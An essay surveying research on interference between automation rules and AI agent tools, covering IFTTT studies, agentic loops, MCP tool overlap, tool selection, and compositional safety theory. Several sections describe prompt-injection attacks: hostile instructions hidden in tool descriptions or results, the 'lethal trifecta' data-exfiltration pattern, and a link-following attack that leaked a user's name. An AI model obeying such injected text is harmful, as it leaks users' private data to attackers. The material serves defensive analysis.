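Interference matters less if users can predict it. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) tests whether they can, in an experiment with 153 online participants. It distinguishes different ways rules can treat time, for example as momentary events or as lasting states, and lists ten classes of bug involving the flow of control, timing and mistaken expectations. Each participant worked with one way of treating time and predicted what a series of ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules had a bug. For most of the ten classes, participants found it harder to predict the behaviour correctly when the bug was present.

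These participants could see the rules and had been asked to think about what the rules would do, unlike people who wrote one rule in spring and another in autumn. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) describes a tool that highlights possible problems and simulates the rules step by step. In a study of 15 users, the tool helped people identify and understand such problems, which were hard to discover on existing platforms.

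However, people may understand an interaction and not mind it. In a survey of 447 people about tools that check trigger-action rules, participants did not necessarily regard the patterns that the tools flag as undesirable. Their ability to state what they wanted also varied widely between scenarios. More than 90% wrote a suitable policy for their home in some, and nobody did in others. This agrees with Zave's point about forwarded calls, that a checking program can find an interaction but needs a statement of what the user intends, which users can't always give.

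### What real users had installed

Three years after the 50% figure appeared, some of the same researchers asked how much of this risk was real. For *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020), Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues recruited 28 IFTTT users through home-automation forums. The participants answered a survey and let a browser extension copy their 732 applets. Each had between 5 and 66 applets, with an average of 26, so the earlier guess of 20 to 40 was reasonable.

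The automatic analysis, with updated labels, flagged 57% of the rules. Cobb and colleagues then reviewed the flagged rules by type, using the rules' titles and participants' comments, and found that most posed little danger. Many rules copied something to an online folder or spreadsheet, which the analysis had treated as possibly shared. Participants answered questions about 41 of these rules, and the folder or document was private in every case. Nearly two-thirds of the integrity violations only wrote to a log or notified the user. Other rules seemed to send messages to others but actually sent them to the user. The researchers concluded that just over 3% of all the rules could cause real harm by leaking information, and that between 8 and 9% carried a serious risk of someone else controlling them.

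Four participants had experienced harm, or at least unwanted results, from causes other than the violations the analysis looks for. One had just turned on his phone's location service in Disneyland when IFTTT wrongly detected that he was still at home and unlocked his door. Another had set up a rule incorrectly and flooded his Twitter account with posts. A third found an unwanted Facebook post and was "unsure of which applet did it". With dozens of rules running in the background, even an experienced user could be unable to tell what had caused an unwanted result.

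Cobb and colleagues also found risks that the earlier analysis had missed. Rules about doors, motion and phones joining the Wi-Fi recorded the movements of family members, a babysitter and possibly neighbours, who had not set up the rules and might not know about them. About 22% of the rules were especially likely to respond to other people.

The study is good evidence that a count of possible violations greatly exaggerates the practical risk of individual rules. It's weaker evidence about interference, because Cobb and colleagues deliberately judged each rule separately and did not look for chains. The 66% figure for sets of rules therefore still lacks a comparable check against real configurations. The sample was also small and unusual. Of the 28 participants, 27 were men, most had a degree, and all came from enthusiast forums. People who had suffered badly from an automation might have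 stopped visiting those forums.

### Agents that do not stop

Agents settle competition between features differently from telephones and IFTTT. The designers of a telephone switch can fix priorities in advance, and on IFTTT, every rule attached to a trigger runs when that trigger fires. In an agent, the model chooses based on the situation, so two tools that could handle the same request don't both run automatically. This could prevent some interference, since the model may notice that two instructions conflict and ask the user. But no specification determines which tool or instruction will prevail, and the model may choose differently next time. A separate problem is that the model may confuse tools with similar descriptions.

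The best evidence on agents comes from *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies "infinite agentic loops." Agents normally loop because they must call the model again after each tool result. A loop becomes a failure when it keeps making costly calls or adding to the stored conversation with no effective limit.

A virtual assistant published by the chip company NVIDIA contains an example. If the model neither calls a tool nor writes any usable text, the assistant's code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again. Retrying after an empty answer and keeping the earlier messages are each sensible, but together they make each attempt send a longer conversation to the model. The code sets no maximum number of attempts, so a model that keeps returning nothing could run up charges until somebody intervenes.

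In another project, Bisheng, the code loops for as long as the model outputs web search requests. It adds each request to the conversation and calls the model again. Only the model's output can end the loop.

Hou and colleagues built a program to find such cycles in source code and applied it to 6,549 public projects written in Python. It reported 74 possible failures, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The largest groups were:

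- 17 cases of retrying after an error without a limit,
- 16 cases of repeated tool calls without a limit,
- 14 conversations between several agents with no maximum number of turns.

Almost all of the 68 could exhaust a budget for model calls, and 19 could fill the model's context. This can happen without an attacker, although Hou and colleagues point out that someone could trigger such a loop with a suitable input.

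The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined. This is probably an underestimate, because a comparison with two other methods turned up seven failures that the program had missed, and the program doesn't check for agents that keep working without making progress. The researchers found code that could loop but didn't observe agents looping, although they cite reports from developers whose agents did get stuck. The projects were also complete applications, so most of the parts in a loop probably came from the same developer. The study gives no rate for loops between tools that a user added separately.

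Hou and colleagues stress that a limit must cover the whole cycle. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns, and an evaluator restarts it whenever the result isn't good enough. Each run stops within ten turns, but nothing limits the number of restarts.

A user could build a loop like the IFTTT one between missed calls and appointments from installed parts. For example, an agent might start whenever an e-mail arrives and have a skill that files each request as a ticket through a support server, which confirms every new ticket by e-mail. If the agent treats the confirmation as a request, it files another ticket, and another confirmation arrives. Each run consists of a few calls and ends normally, so a limit on turns would not stop the loop. A fixed rule would certainly fall into the loop, whereas a model might recognise that the confirmation is not a request. That makes the loop less likely,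 but a successful trial with one e-mail would not rule it out, because a slightly different confirmation could set it off later.

### Two tools, one record

Two tools can also conflict when both change the same data. For example, an agent might have access to a customer's record through both a sales tool and a billing tool. The customer writes to say she has moved from Old Street to New Street and has a new phone number.

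1. The agent reads the record through the sales tool. It contains the old address and the old number.
2. It calls the billing tool, which changes the address to New Street.
3. It calls the sales tool to save the new phone number. This tool replaces the whole record and requires every field, so the model fills in the address from the copy it read in step 1.

The record now has the new number and the old address. Both tools ran correctly and returned success. The error came from the outdated copy, which stayed in the model's context after the billing tool changed the original. In the table of mechanisms, this is one feature undoing the other's effect.

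Developers know how to prevent this by having the sales tool change only the fields it receives, or refuse to save if the record has changed since the agent read it. But a developer who tests the sales tool alone has little reason to add either protection, because nothing else changes the record during the test. A careful model might reread the record before saving, but the user can't count on that.

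Skills can produce slower conflicts of the same kind. If one skill archives every message after the agent has answered it, and another prepares a weekly report from the messages still in the inbox, the report will leave out the work the agent completed. Unlike a loop, this costs nothing and produces no error message. Hou and colleagues' program searches only for loops, so their figures don't measure how often tools overwrite or undo each other's work. Measuring that would require logs that record which tool changed which item, and when.

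The older studies suggest that such interference will become more common in agents as people add parts, and that much of it will be trivial. IFTTT users had many flagged rules but few serious incidents. One reason for this may not apply to agents. Cobb and colleagues judged 28% of the rules flagged for secrecy to be low risk because the action could only change the state of a device, such as turning on a lamp, which reveals very little. An agent's tools can write e-mails, documents and database records, so interference between them can do much more harm than interference between rules that only change a device's state.

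## How tools disturb each other through the model's context

In an agent, one tool can disturb another without running, whereas two tools can overwrite each other's work only if both run. The model's context holds the descriptions and results of all the tools together, so a new tool can change how the model uses the old ones even though their code stays the same. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* calls this change "distraction". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, points out that the protocol does not isolate servers from each other by default.

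*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports a test of this effect on two small vision models. The models answered questions about images, first without a tool and then with an image tool described in the context but forbidden to use. Average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% in one model and from 53.0% to 40.0% in the other. The tool never ran, so the drop came from the added text, though some of it may be due to the ban. When the models were allowed to use the tool, the second model's accuracy rose to 61.2%, while the first's stayed about the same, at 42.2%. The effect is probably smaller in most commercial agents, which use much stronger models.

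Removing a tool doesn't always end its influence either. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes cases where models called a tool that had been removed but still appeared in the conversation history, and the host ran it anyway.

### What 1,470 servers put into the context

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* named the problem in September 2025. Tool-space interference occurs when reasonable tools or agents make the whole system less effective when present together. The agent may take more steps, recover badly from errors, fail at the task or use more tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for.

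The researchers sampled servers from the public registry Smithery and hand-picked popular ones from another, Docker MCP Hub. They launched each server and discarded duplicates, empty servers and those that failed to start, leaving 1,470. A program listed each server's tools, and GPT-4.1 wrote a plan to call every tool at least once. Many of the most popular servers require authorization, so the researchers could often read their tool lists but not test them properly.

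In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne found name collisions among 775 tools. The most common name was `search`, on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query`, on 11 each. They explain that model providers reject a request that contains two tools with the same name. Adding a server could therefore stop a working agent. Clients such as Claude Code avoid this by adding a prefix to each tool's name. The software can then distinguish the tools, but the model still has to choose between, say, `brave_web_search` and `tavily_web_search`, and the names don't indicate which one the user prefers.

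Half the tools that GPT-4.1 called successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5's 400,000-token context could hold. Seven others would each have filled that context in two calls. Since all results share the context, a long one takes up room that other tools need. If a document tool fills the context, the host has to shorten or drop something, possibly a customer number that another tool returned earlier.

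MCP also lets a server flag a result as an error. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without this flag (59%) contained errors. One search tool returned only "error: job", and another returned a message suggesting a retry "with 0 or fewer IDs". A model that treats such text as valid output may pass it on to the next tool. However, 59% is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers lacked authorization for many services and a model both made up the test inputs and judged the results.

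All these figures describe individual servers. Microsoft Research did not install servers in combination and measure how much worse an agent performed, so the survey shows that the conditions for interference are common, but not how often interference occurs.

### Three views of one branch

The study's main example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator assigns work to four other agents. One writes code, one runs commands in a terminal, one browses the web and one reads files. Suppose a user adds a fifth agent with GitHub's MCP server. A project on GitHub can have several branches, which are parallel versions that developers edit separately. The orchestrator can now reach the same project through the browser, the command line or the MCP server, and each may have a different view of it. A task could go wrong like this:

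1. The browsing agent opens the branch `login-fix` on GitHub's website and reports that it is looking at that branch.
2. The orchestrator asks the terminal agent to correct a file. The terminal's copy of the project is still on the branch `main`, because switching branches in a browser has no effect there.
3. The terminal agent corrects the file on `main` and reports success.
4. The orchestrator checks `login-fix` through the MCP server and finds the old file.

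Every report was accurate, but the orchestrator may treat the correction as failed and order it again. Signing in causes similar confusion, because authorizing the MCP server does not sign the user in on the website. The agents are working from different assumptions about which branch they are on, but nothing has been overwritten, unlike in the case of the customer record that lost its new address.

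Microsoft Research gives the GitHub case as an illustration and did not measure how often it happens. An agent could avoid the confusion by checking in the terminal which branch it is on, though this would take another step. Magentic-One's developers control all its parts, so they could also give the orchestrator examples of the right choice. But as Easterbrook and Payne note, when users extend an agent themselves, its developers can no longer assume they know which tools it has.

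*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) provides some evidence on giving an agent two ways to do the same task. It compared models that could operate a computer only through its screen with models that also had MCP tools. The tools improved overall accuracy and reduced the number of steps, so a second route is often worth having. Accuracy was lower on tasks with more tools available, but those tasks were also harder, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more tools from that of difficulty.

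### How many tools a model can handle

In 2025 the usual advice was to give a model few tools. Microsoft Research noted that OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and suggested fewer than 20, and cited a study in which large sets of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%. Most servers in Microsoft's survey had four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91 and the largest had 256. The coding programs Cursor and Cline allowed at most 40 tools, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025). Models have improved a lot since then, so these limits need newer evidence.

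The most detailed comes from Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*. They used the catalogue of a workplace assistant with 584 tools, including several for e-mail and several for managing projects. They gave models requests along with between 51 and 584 tools, and scored the choices with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the chosen tools that suit the request. Recall (R) is the share of the suitable tools that the model chose. If three e-mail tools suit the request and the model picks one of them, P is 1, R is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5.

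When requests described a need without naming a tool, such as e-mailing the team about a deadline, GPT-5.4's average F1 fell from 58.2% with 51 tools to 42.1% with all 584. F1 stayed above 90% at every catalogue size when the request named the tool. The low scores overstate the trouble for users, because F1 penalizes the model for leaving out any suitable tool, and users often need only one. The average number of suitable tools per request rose from 1.6 to 3.2 as the catalogue grew. But precision also fell, from 68% to 60%, so a larger share of the tools the model chose were wrong.

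An added tool can divert requests from others. With the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 wrongly sent a specific request to a general-purpose agent in 19% of its choices. A user who installs a broad "assistant" tool may find that the specialised ones are used less, although they work as well as before.

Other tests found smaller effects or none. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) reports only a slight decline as the number of candidate tools grew. VentureBeat reported on an OpenAI test with 250 tasks and 36 MCP servers, in which GPT-5.4 was as accurate with every tool in its context as when it had to search for them. The number of tools probably matters less than how much they overlap and how vague the requests are. Gillespie and Perry's catalogue had a lot of overlap, and they expect a slower decline where tools are more distinct.

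There is little evidence on the latest models. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, still warns that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 tools. It gives no figures for individual models, so the threshold may be out of date for the strongest ones.

### Searching for tools instead of listing them

Developers increasingly keep most tools out of the context until the model needs them. In Anthropic's version this works as follows:

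1. The application sends all the tool definitions to Anthropic's servers but marks most of them as deferred.
2. The model's context at first contains only a search tool and the tools that the application did not defer, ideally the three to five most used.
3. For a question about the weather, the model searches for "weather". The servers compare this with the deferred tools' names, descriptions and arguments, and return up to five matches unless the model asks for more.
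4. The definitions of the matching tools enter the context, and the model calls one of them.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes five servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before any work begins, and reports that tool search reduces token use by 85%. In the company's internal tests, search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5, which had less to gain because it handled the full list better. In Gillespie and Perry's test, shortlisting the 20 tools whose descriptions best matched the request raised GPT-5.4's F1 on the full catalogue from 42.1% to 52.5%.

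Search also changes who selects the tools. Previously the user chose what to install and the model chose from all of it. Now a search program determines which installed tools the model can consider, and the application's developer decides which ones skip the search. Users may also have some control, as in GitHub's command-line agent, where they can keep a particular server's tools always loaded. Tool developers gain influence too, because the wording of a tool's description determines whether the search finds it. Models using OpenAI's *Tool search* may at first see only a server's name and general description, so a vague description can hide a useful tool.

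If the search misses a tool, the model may not learn that the user has it. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) put 511 tools behind a keyword search, and the three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools they needed. Gillespie and Perry's shortlist left out every suitable tool in about 9% of requests, but it also cut the model's own misses from 31% to 10%, so it was worth using. Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Plan or Retrieve First?* that searching with the user's own words worked better for tasks that needed one tool, while for tasks that needed several, it worked better if the model first described the functions it expected to need and searched for those.

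Tools can still interfere with each other under this arrangement. Unrelated tools stay out of the context, but similar ones compete for places in the results. If a user adds five calendar tools to the one they rely on, the new ones might fill all five places. Installing a server can also change how the model reaches tools from other servers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that measures the total length of the tool definitions from servers and plug-ins. If they would exceed 10% of the context, Hermes replaces them all with three tools for searching, describing and calling, so adding one server can trigger this change for every server's tools.

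### Steering by accident

The effect of small wording differences on a model's choices is clearest among tools that do the same job. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined records of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named `send_email`, which used 78 different sets of parameters. They then gave five models requests and equivalent tools that differed in only one respect, and varied the order of the tools. When the address field was named `to` in one tool and `recipient_id` in the other, the models chose the second tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the second tool's field was named `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35% to 51%. The models apparently interpreted `recipient_id` as an account number, since the preference for `to` disappeared when both fields had the same description.

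Li and colleagues describe the choice with a formula:

Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Pr(i) is the probability that the model picks the tool in position i. xᵢ is 1 if that tool has the more common wording and 0 if not, β is the strength of the model's preference for that wording, and γᵢ is the advantage of the position. The denominator sums over all the tools, so adding one reduces the probability of every other. If a model has no preference, a third equivalent tool lowers the probability of each of the first two from 1/2 to 1/3. When two e-mail tools differed in several respects at once, GPT-5.4 mini's β for the parameter name was 3.92, which means odds of about 50 to 1 in favour of the tool that calls it `to` if the tools are otherwise equal.

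The order of the tools also affected which one the models chose. When two tools for placing orders differed only in the name of the tool or the server, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. But when a request required something that only one tool offered, such as sending a copy to a third person, every model chose that tool every time. So the models responded to differences that affected the request, and relied on wording and order when the tools looked equivalent.

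Tools that look equivalent may still differ in ways that matter to the user. Suppose a company's agent has a server for ordinary mail, with the field `recipient_id`, and someone adds another for newsletters, with the field `to`. The agent might start sending ordinary replies from the newsletter address, though neither developer made a mistake. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show how often it would happen. The models handled single requests, with step-by-step reasoning off or set to a minimum, and a model that reasoned about the two servers might notice the difference.

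A tool's output can steer the model in the same way. If a wiki tool returns a page with instructions for staff to update the project ticket after every edit, the agent may then call the ticket tool. The page's author was writing for colleagues, and the user may want the ticket updated. But the wiki tool has affected the use of the ticket tool in a way that neither tool's developer planned.

### Steering by design

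Someone can also write such text on purpose. *MCP-38* calls it cross-server shadowing when hidden instructions from one server change how an agent uses another server's tools. Instructions in a tool's description can do this even if that tool never runs.

Fang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*, tested hostile text in both tool descriptions and results. They gave eight models 20 tasks from a simulated shop and a text-based crafting game, and phrased the hostile instructions in six ways. The plainest phrasing succeeded in 10% of cases with Doubao-1.5-Pro, 21% with GPT-4o and 67% with Qwen3-14B, as judged by a content-moderation program. The agents' accuracy on their real tasks also fell, by between 25% and 85% in relative terms. These figures average over descriptions and results, so we can't tell which worked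 better. They also measure the effect on the whole task, not on the use of one particular tool.

Three of the models recognised every plain attack when the researchers asked them directly whether the service was malicious, but some disguised attacks went undetected. Agents therefore sometimes followed text that the same models could have identified as hostile.

All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, but stronger models may not be safer. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises MCPTox, a larger test using 45 real servers, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. One possible reason is that they follow instructions more reliably, including hostile ones. Preselecting tools gives attackers another target. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) found that a hostile tool description could fully control a language model that chose tools for the agent.

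Deliberate cases still seem rare in public registries. When Li and Gao scanned tens of thousands of servers for misleading descriptions, their program flagged only 18. It may have missed some, but most users are probably much more likely to encounter accidental ones.

### What ports ruled out

Groupware's ports blocked mismatched connections and also kept an unconnected component from affecting the search. The component's label was only for people to read. The tailoring studies therefore give no reason to expect that merely adding a part would change how the others behave. Telephone features are a closer precedent for such an effect, but they too had to respond to a call before they could interfere. MCP's input schemas still catch an argument of the wrong form, such as a number where a tool expects text, but they can't detect that a correctly formed address came from the wrong tool's output.

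In some newer agents, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, which brings back part of what ports provided. Results pass from one tool to the next inside the program, and only the final output enters the context. In Anthropic's example, the program adds up more than 2,000 expense items to find the few people who exceeded a travel budget, and only their names reach the model. Rai tested this method, combined with tool search, against ordinary MCP calls on tasks in a simulated office with 42 tools. With the combined method, the success rate of the open model Qwen3.8-27B rose from 85.7% to 99.2%, and it used 84% fewer tokens.

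Rai also removed the models' notes on what form each tool's results would take. The success rate fell by 22.7 percentage points for one of the three models and by 39.5 for another, but barely changed for Qwen. Groupware users got the same kind of information from typed output ports. But writing a program protects the model much better from long outputs than from misleading descriptions, because the model still decides what to connect after reading the tools' descriptions.

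## Why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

A model can pass the output of almost any tool to any other, so a safety check has to cover what an agent's tools can do in combination. Basic set theory shows that checking each tool separately is not enough.

### The union of capabilities

Give each tool t a set of capabilities C(t). A policy is a list of forbidden sets of capabilities, and a tool passes if C(t) contains none of them. But an agent with n tools has all their capabilities at once:

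C(t₁) ∪ C(t₂) ∪ ... ∪ C(tₙ)

An installation passes only if this union contains no forbidden set.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy with ten forbidden sets of capabilities, one of which combines reading files with sending data out. Suppose a user installs a research assistant that can only read files and a helper that can only use the network. Each passes the policy on its own because neither has both capabilities. Together they fail, because the agent could now read a private file and send it to a stranger. If the combined capabilities contain no forbidden set, then no single tool's capabilities do either.

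Military computer security had the same problem decades ago. To limit leaks, the rules barred any single system from processing both unclassified and top-secret data. Anderson's *Security Engineering* shows how easily engineers could defeat this rule by connecting two approved systems, one for unclassified and secret data and the other for secret and top-secret data. Each system obeyed the rule, but together they handled all three levels.

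The union treats all tools as connected, which suits agents better than groupware with its ports, unless the host keeps some tools apart.

### Three tools that fail only together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against the best-known forbidden set for agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. When an agent has all three, a prompt injection in a web page can make it send private data to the attacker.

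An agent might have a notes tool that reads the user's private notes, a page reader that opens stored copies of public web pages, and a messenger that sends text to any address. The policy forbids only the combination of all three capabilities.

| Installed tools | Private data | Untrusted content | Sending out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes tool and page reader | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
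| Notes tool and messenger | Yes | No | Yes | Passes |
| Page reader and messenger | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |

Every pair of tools can pass testing even when three together are unsafe. How many tools a tester must try together depends on the largest combination of capabilities the policy forbids. One tool per capability is enough to complete a forbidden combination, so if the largest has three capabilities, every unsafe installation contains an unsafe group of at most three tools. If every forbidden combination has two capabilities, testing pairs is enough.

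With 20 tools there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At ten minutes per test, the pairs would take about 32 hours and the triples 190 hours. A twenty-first tool would add 20 pairs and 190 triples. These numbers matter to people who want to observe how tools behave together. A program that has the right capability labels can skip the tests, because it only has to take the union of the tools' capabilities and compare it with the forbidden sets.

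Tools are hard to label correctly because one tool can have several capabilities. The page reader in the example opens stored copies because an ordinary browsing tool can also send data out, by putting it in the web address it requests. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted text, since anyone can write to it. Willison describes a GitHub server that had all three capabilities. Real installations may therefore need only one or two tools to complete the trifecta, and a tool with a missing label could pass a check it should fail.

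The choice of forbidden sets matters just as much. The calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment had private data and a way to send it, but no attacker's text was involved, so a policy that forbids only the trifecta would have allowed it. Forbidding any agent from having both private data and a way to send it would have blocked this one, but it would also have blocked many useful assistants.

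### Capabilities that lead to other capabilities

Tools can together give an agent a capability that none of them lists, so the union of their listed capabilities can be incomplete. Suppose one tool reads the user's e-mail and another fills in web forms. With both, the agent can take over an online account by requesting a password reset through a form and opening the link that arrives by e-mail.

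Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models this with a capability hypergraph, which consists of capabilities and rules. Each rule has a set of conditions and a set of results:

{read e-mail, fill in forms} → {control the account}

The rule applies only when all its conditions are present. An ordinary graph can't express this directly, because each arrow leads from one capability to one other. It would need an artificial node that stands for "both".

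The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can eventually reach from A. To find it:

1. Start with the capabilities in A.
2. Apply every rule whose conditions are all present, and add its results.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.

Spera's example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the user's profile. The first round adds flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The profile and the two searches together then let the assistant compare prices, which leads to the bookings. After five rounds it has twelve capabilities, including a discounted package that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

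A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

The two-tool example has exactly this form, with the theft of a file as f. The trifecta needs a rule with three conditions.

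This can't happen if every rule has a single condition, because each thing the union reaches is already reachable from one of the two sets alone. Spera calls a model with only such rules a "pairwise" graph, a confusing name because it has nothing to do with testing tools in pairs. Testing all pairs would catch Spera's counterexample but miss the trifecta.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have long studied how attackers combine privileges. Wang and colleagues treat the theorem as an existence proof, which doesn't predict how often public skills combine badly. Spera's conclusion that better component design can't fix the failure is too strong. If every route to a harm requires sending data out, and no combination of other capabilities can replace it, then a rule that no tool may send data protects the whole installation, though it also prevents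 anyone from installing a mail tool. Checking tools one at a time can therefore work when a single capability is forbidden, even though it fails when only a combination is.

### How much work the check takes

Computing a closure is fast, even for a large installation. A program keeps a counter for each rule, which starts at the number of conditions in the rule and drops by one whenever the agent gains a capability the rule requires. The rule applies when its counter reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k conditions each, the running time grows in proportion to n + mk.

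Spera adds several theorems about harder problems, and some of them are wrong as stated. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe when any one member is removed. The three capabilities in the trifecta example form such a set. These sets are useful because an installation is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one of them. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would make it one of a class of problems with no known fast general method. But a set of 20 capabilities can be checked by computing 21 closures, one for the whole set and one with each member left out. The theorem could only be true if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe.

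Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow. Suppose a harm requires ten things and the agent has two alternative capabilities for getting each one. Those 20 capabilities form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets, and 40 capabilities arranged in the same way form more than a million.

Spera's own counterexample refutes another theorem, which states that each added capability brings diminishing returns. Alone, u₁ and u₂ add one capability each, but together they add three. A further theorem concerns how hard it is to detect that new capabilities have emerged, but its proof covers only detecting one named capability, not whether any has emerged. None of these errors affects the main theorem, and the corrected results are better for users, because checking one particular installation is easy. Choosing the best safe arrangement is harder. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*,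 an older study of connected secure systems, Gong and Qian found that most problems of this kind are NP-complete, even with very simple access rules.

### What the 42.6% figure measures

To see whether rules with several conditions occur in practice, Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 383 of them (42.6%), at least one step depended on several earlier ones together, as a travel itinerary depends on both a flight and a hotel booking. A graph of single-condition rules can't represent such a step correctly.

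The 42.6% figure describes ordinary dependencies within tasks, not the share of tool combinations that are unsafe. It shows that a checker should allow for rules with several conditions. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. A program labelled the dependencies, and two people who labelled a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand agreed well with each other. Spera has yet to publish results for two further collections with independent labels.

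### When capabilities are partial, temporary or conditional

Spera's model assumes that an agent either has a capability or lacks it, keeps whatever it gains, and can use every rule whose conditions are met. Real tools often break these assumptions, and the consequences depend on which assumption fails.

Many capabilities come in degrees, such as reading one folder or the whole disk. The formal model can treat each level as a separate capability, and the theorem still holds, but somebody has to decide which levels are dangerous. An attack on Claude's chat application shows how hard this is. Willison explains in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the application's browsing tool could not visit an address that Claude had made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by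 following them. Each request revealed only one letter, so a label such as "cannot send data" would have been almost true. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

Capabilities may also be temporary. If the host turns off sending before the agent opens private notes, the agent never has both capabilities at once, and Spera's closure would overestimate the danger. Turning off the notes tool after the agent has read the notes helps much less, because their text is still in the context. A checker for temporary capabilities would therefore have to track what the agent has already read as well as which tools it can call now.

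Conditional capabilities are a bigger problem for the theory. In Spera's model, removing something from a safe set always leaves a safe set. But removing a safeguard, such as a tool that asks the user before any message goes out, makes the agent more dangerous. The list of minimal unsafe sets then no longer describes the boundary between safe and unsafe sets, because safety also depends on which tools are missing.

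Spera leaves open whether the theorem holds when rules apply only with some probability, but it does hold in the three-capability example. If u₁ and u₂ together lead to f 30% of the time and the policy allows a risk of up to 5%, each capability alone has zero risk and passes, but the two together fail.

### Secure systems that leak when connected

Tools can also fail together even when no rule forbids combining them. In the 1980s, computer scientists defined security by what an outsider could learn from a system's behaviour. One such definition, non-interference, originally required that removing all secret inputs leave the public outputs unchanged. McCullough (1988) found in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that such guarantees can be lost when people connect secure systems.

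McCullough later co-wrote a report with a worked example, Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*. It uses a related definition for systems whose behaviour is partly random, under which nothing an outsider sees may rule out any sequence of secret inputs:

1. System A receives secret messages and may send secret messages of its own at any time. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal and then reports publicly whether it has handled an odd or an even number of secret messages. This reveals nothing about what came in, because A may have added a message itself.
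2. System B works the same way but receives its "stop" signal from A.
3. An engineer connects them so that each one's secret outputs go to the other. Both now count every message that passes between them.
4. Suppose they exchange three messages, and someone outside sends one more to A. A has handled four and reports "even", while B has handled three and reports "odd".

Without secret input from outside, the two reports would always match. An observer who sees them differ knows that somebody sent a secret message, even though each system is secure on its own. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

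Feedback causes much of the difficulty. Anderson describes an encryption device that combines two secret inputs with a random key and also outputs the key on a protected line. If someone connects that line to the second input, the key cancels out and the first input appears unencrypted. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives composition when there is no feedback. Agents are rarely free of feedback, since each tool result returns to the model and influences the next call.

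Some security properties of single parts do carry over to the whole. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property, called restrictiveness, that a combined system has whenever all its parts have it. Roughly, a secret input may not change anything inside a system that could later affect its public behaviour. This would be very hard to achieve for an agent's model, because everything the model reads can affect what it does next.

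A single log may not reveal such a leak either. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, points out that security properties of this kind depend on all the runs a system could have, not on any single run. The reports "even" from A and "odd" from B look harmless unless the observer knows that this pair could not occur without a secret input.

### From possible harm to likely harm

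The capability model shows what an agent could do, but an agent with all three trifecta capabilities may run for years without leaking anything. The order of the calls and their content both matter. If an agent calls the notes tool, the page reader and the messenger once each, only the two of six possible orders that end with the messenger allow the attack. The notes may contain passwords or a shopping list, and the message may go to a stranger or back to the user. Methods that track information flow try to account for these differences.

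Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, add likelihood with a simple formula for the risk of a path, meaning a particular sequence of skills:

r = a × q

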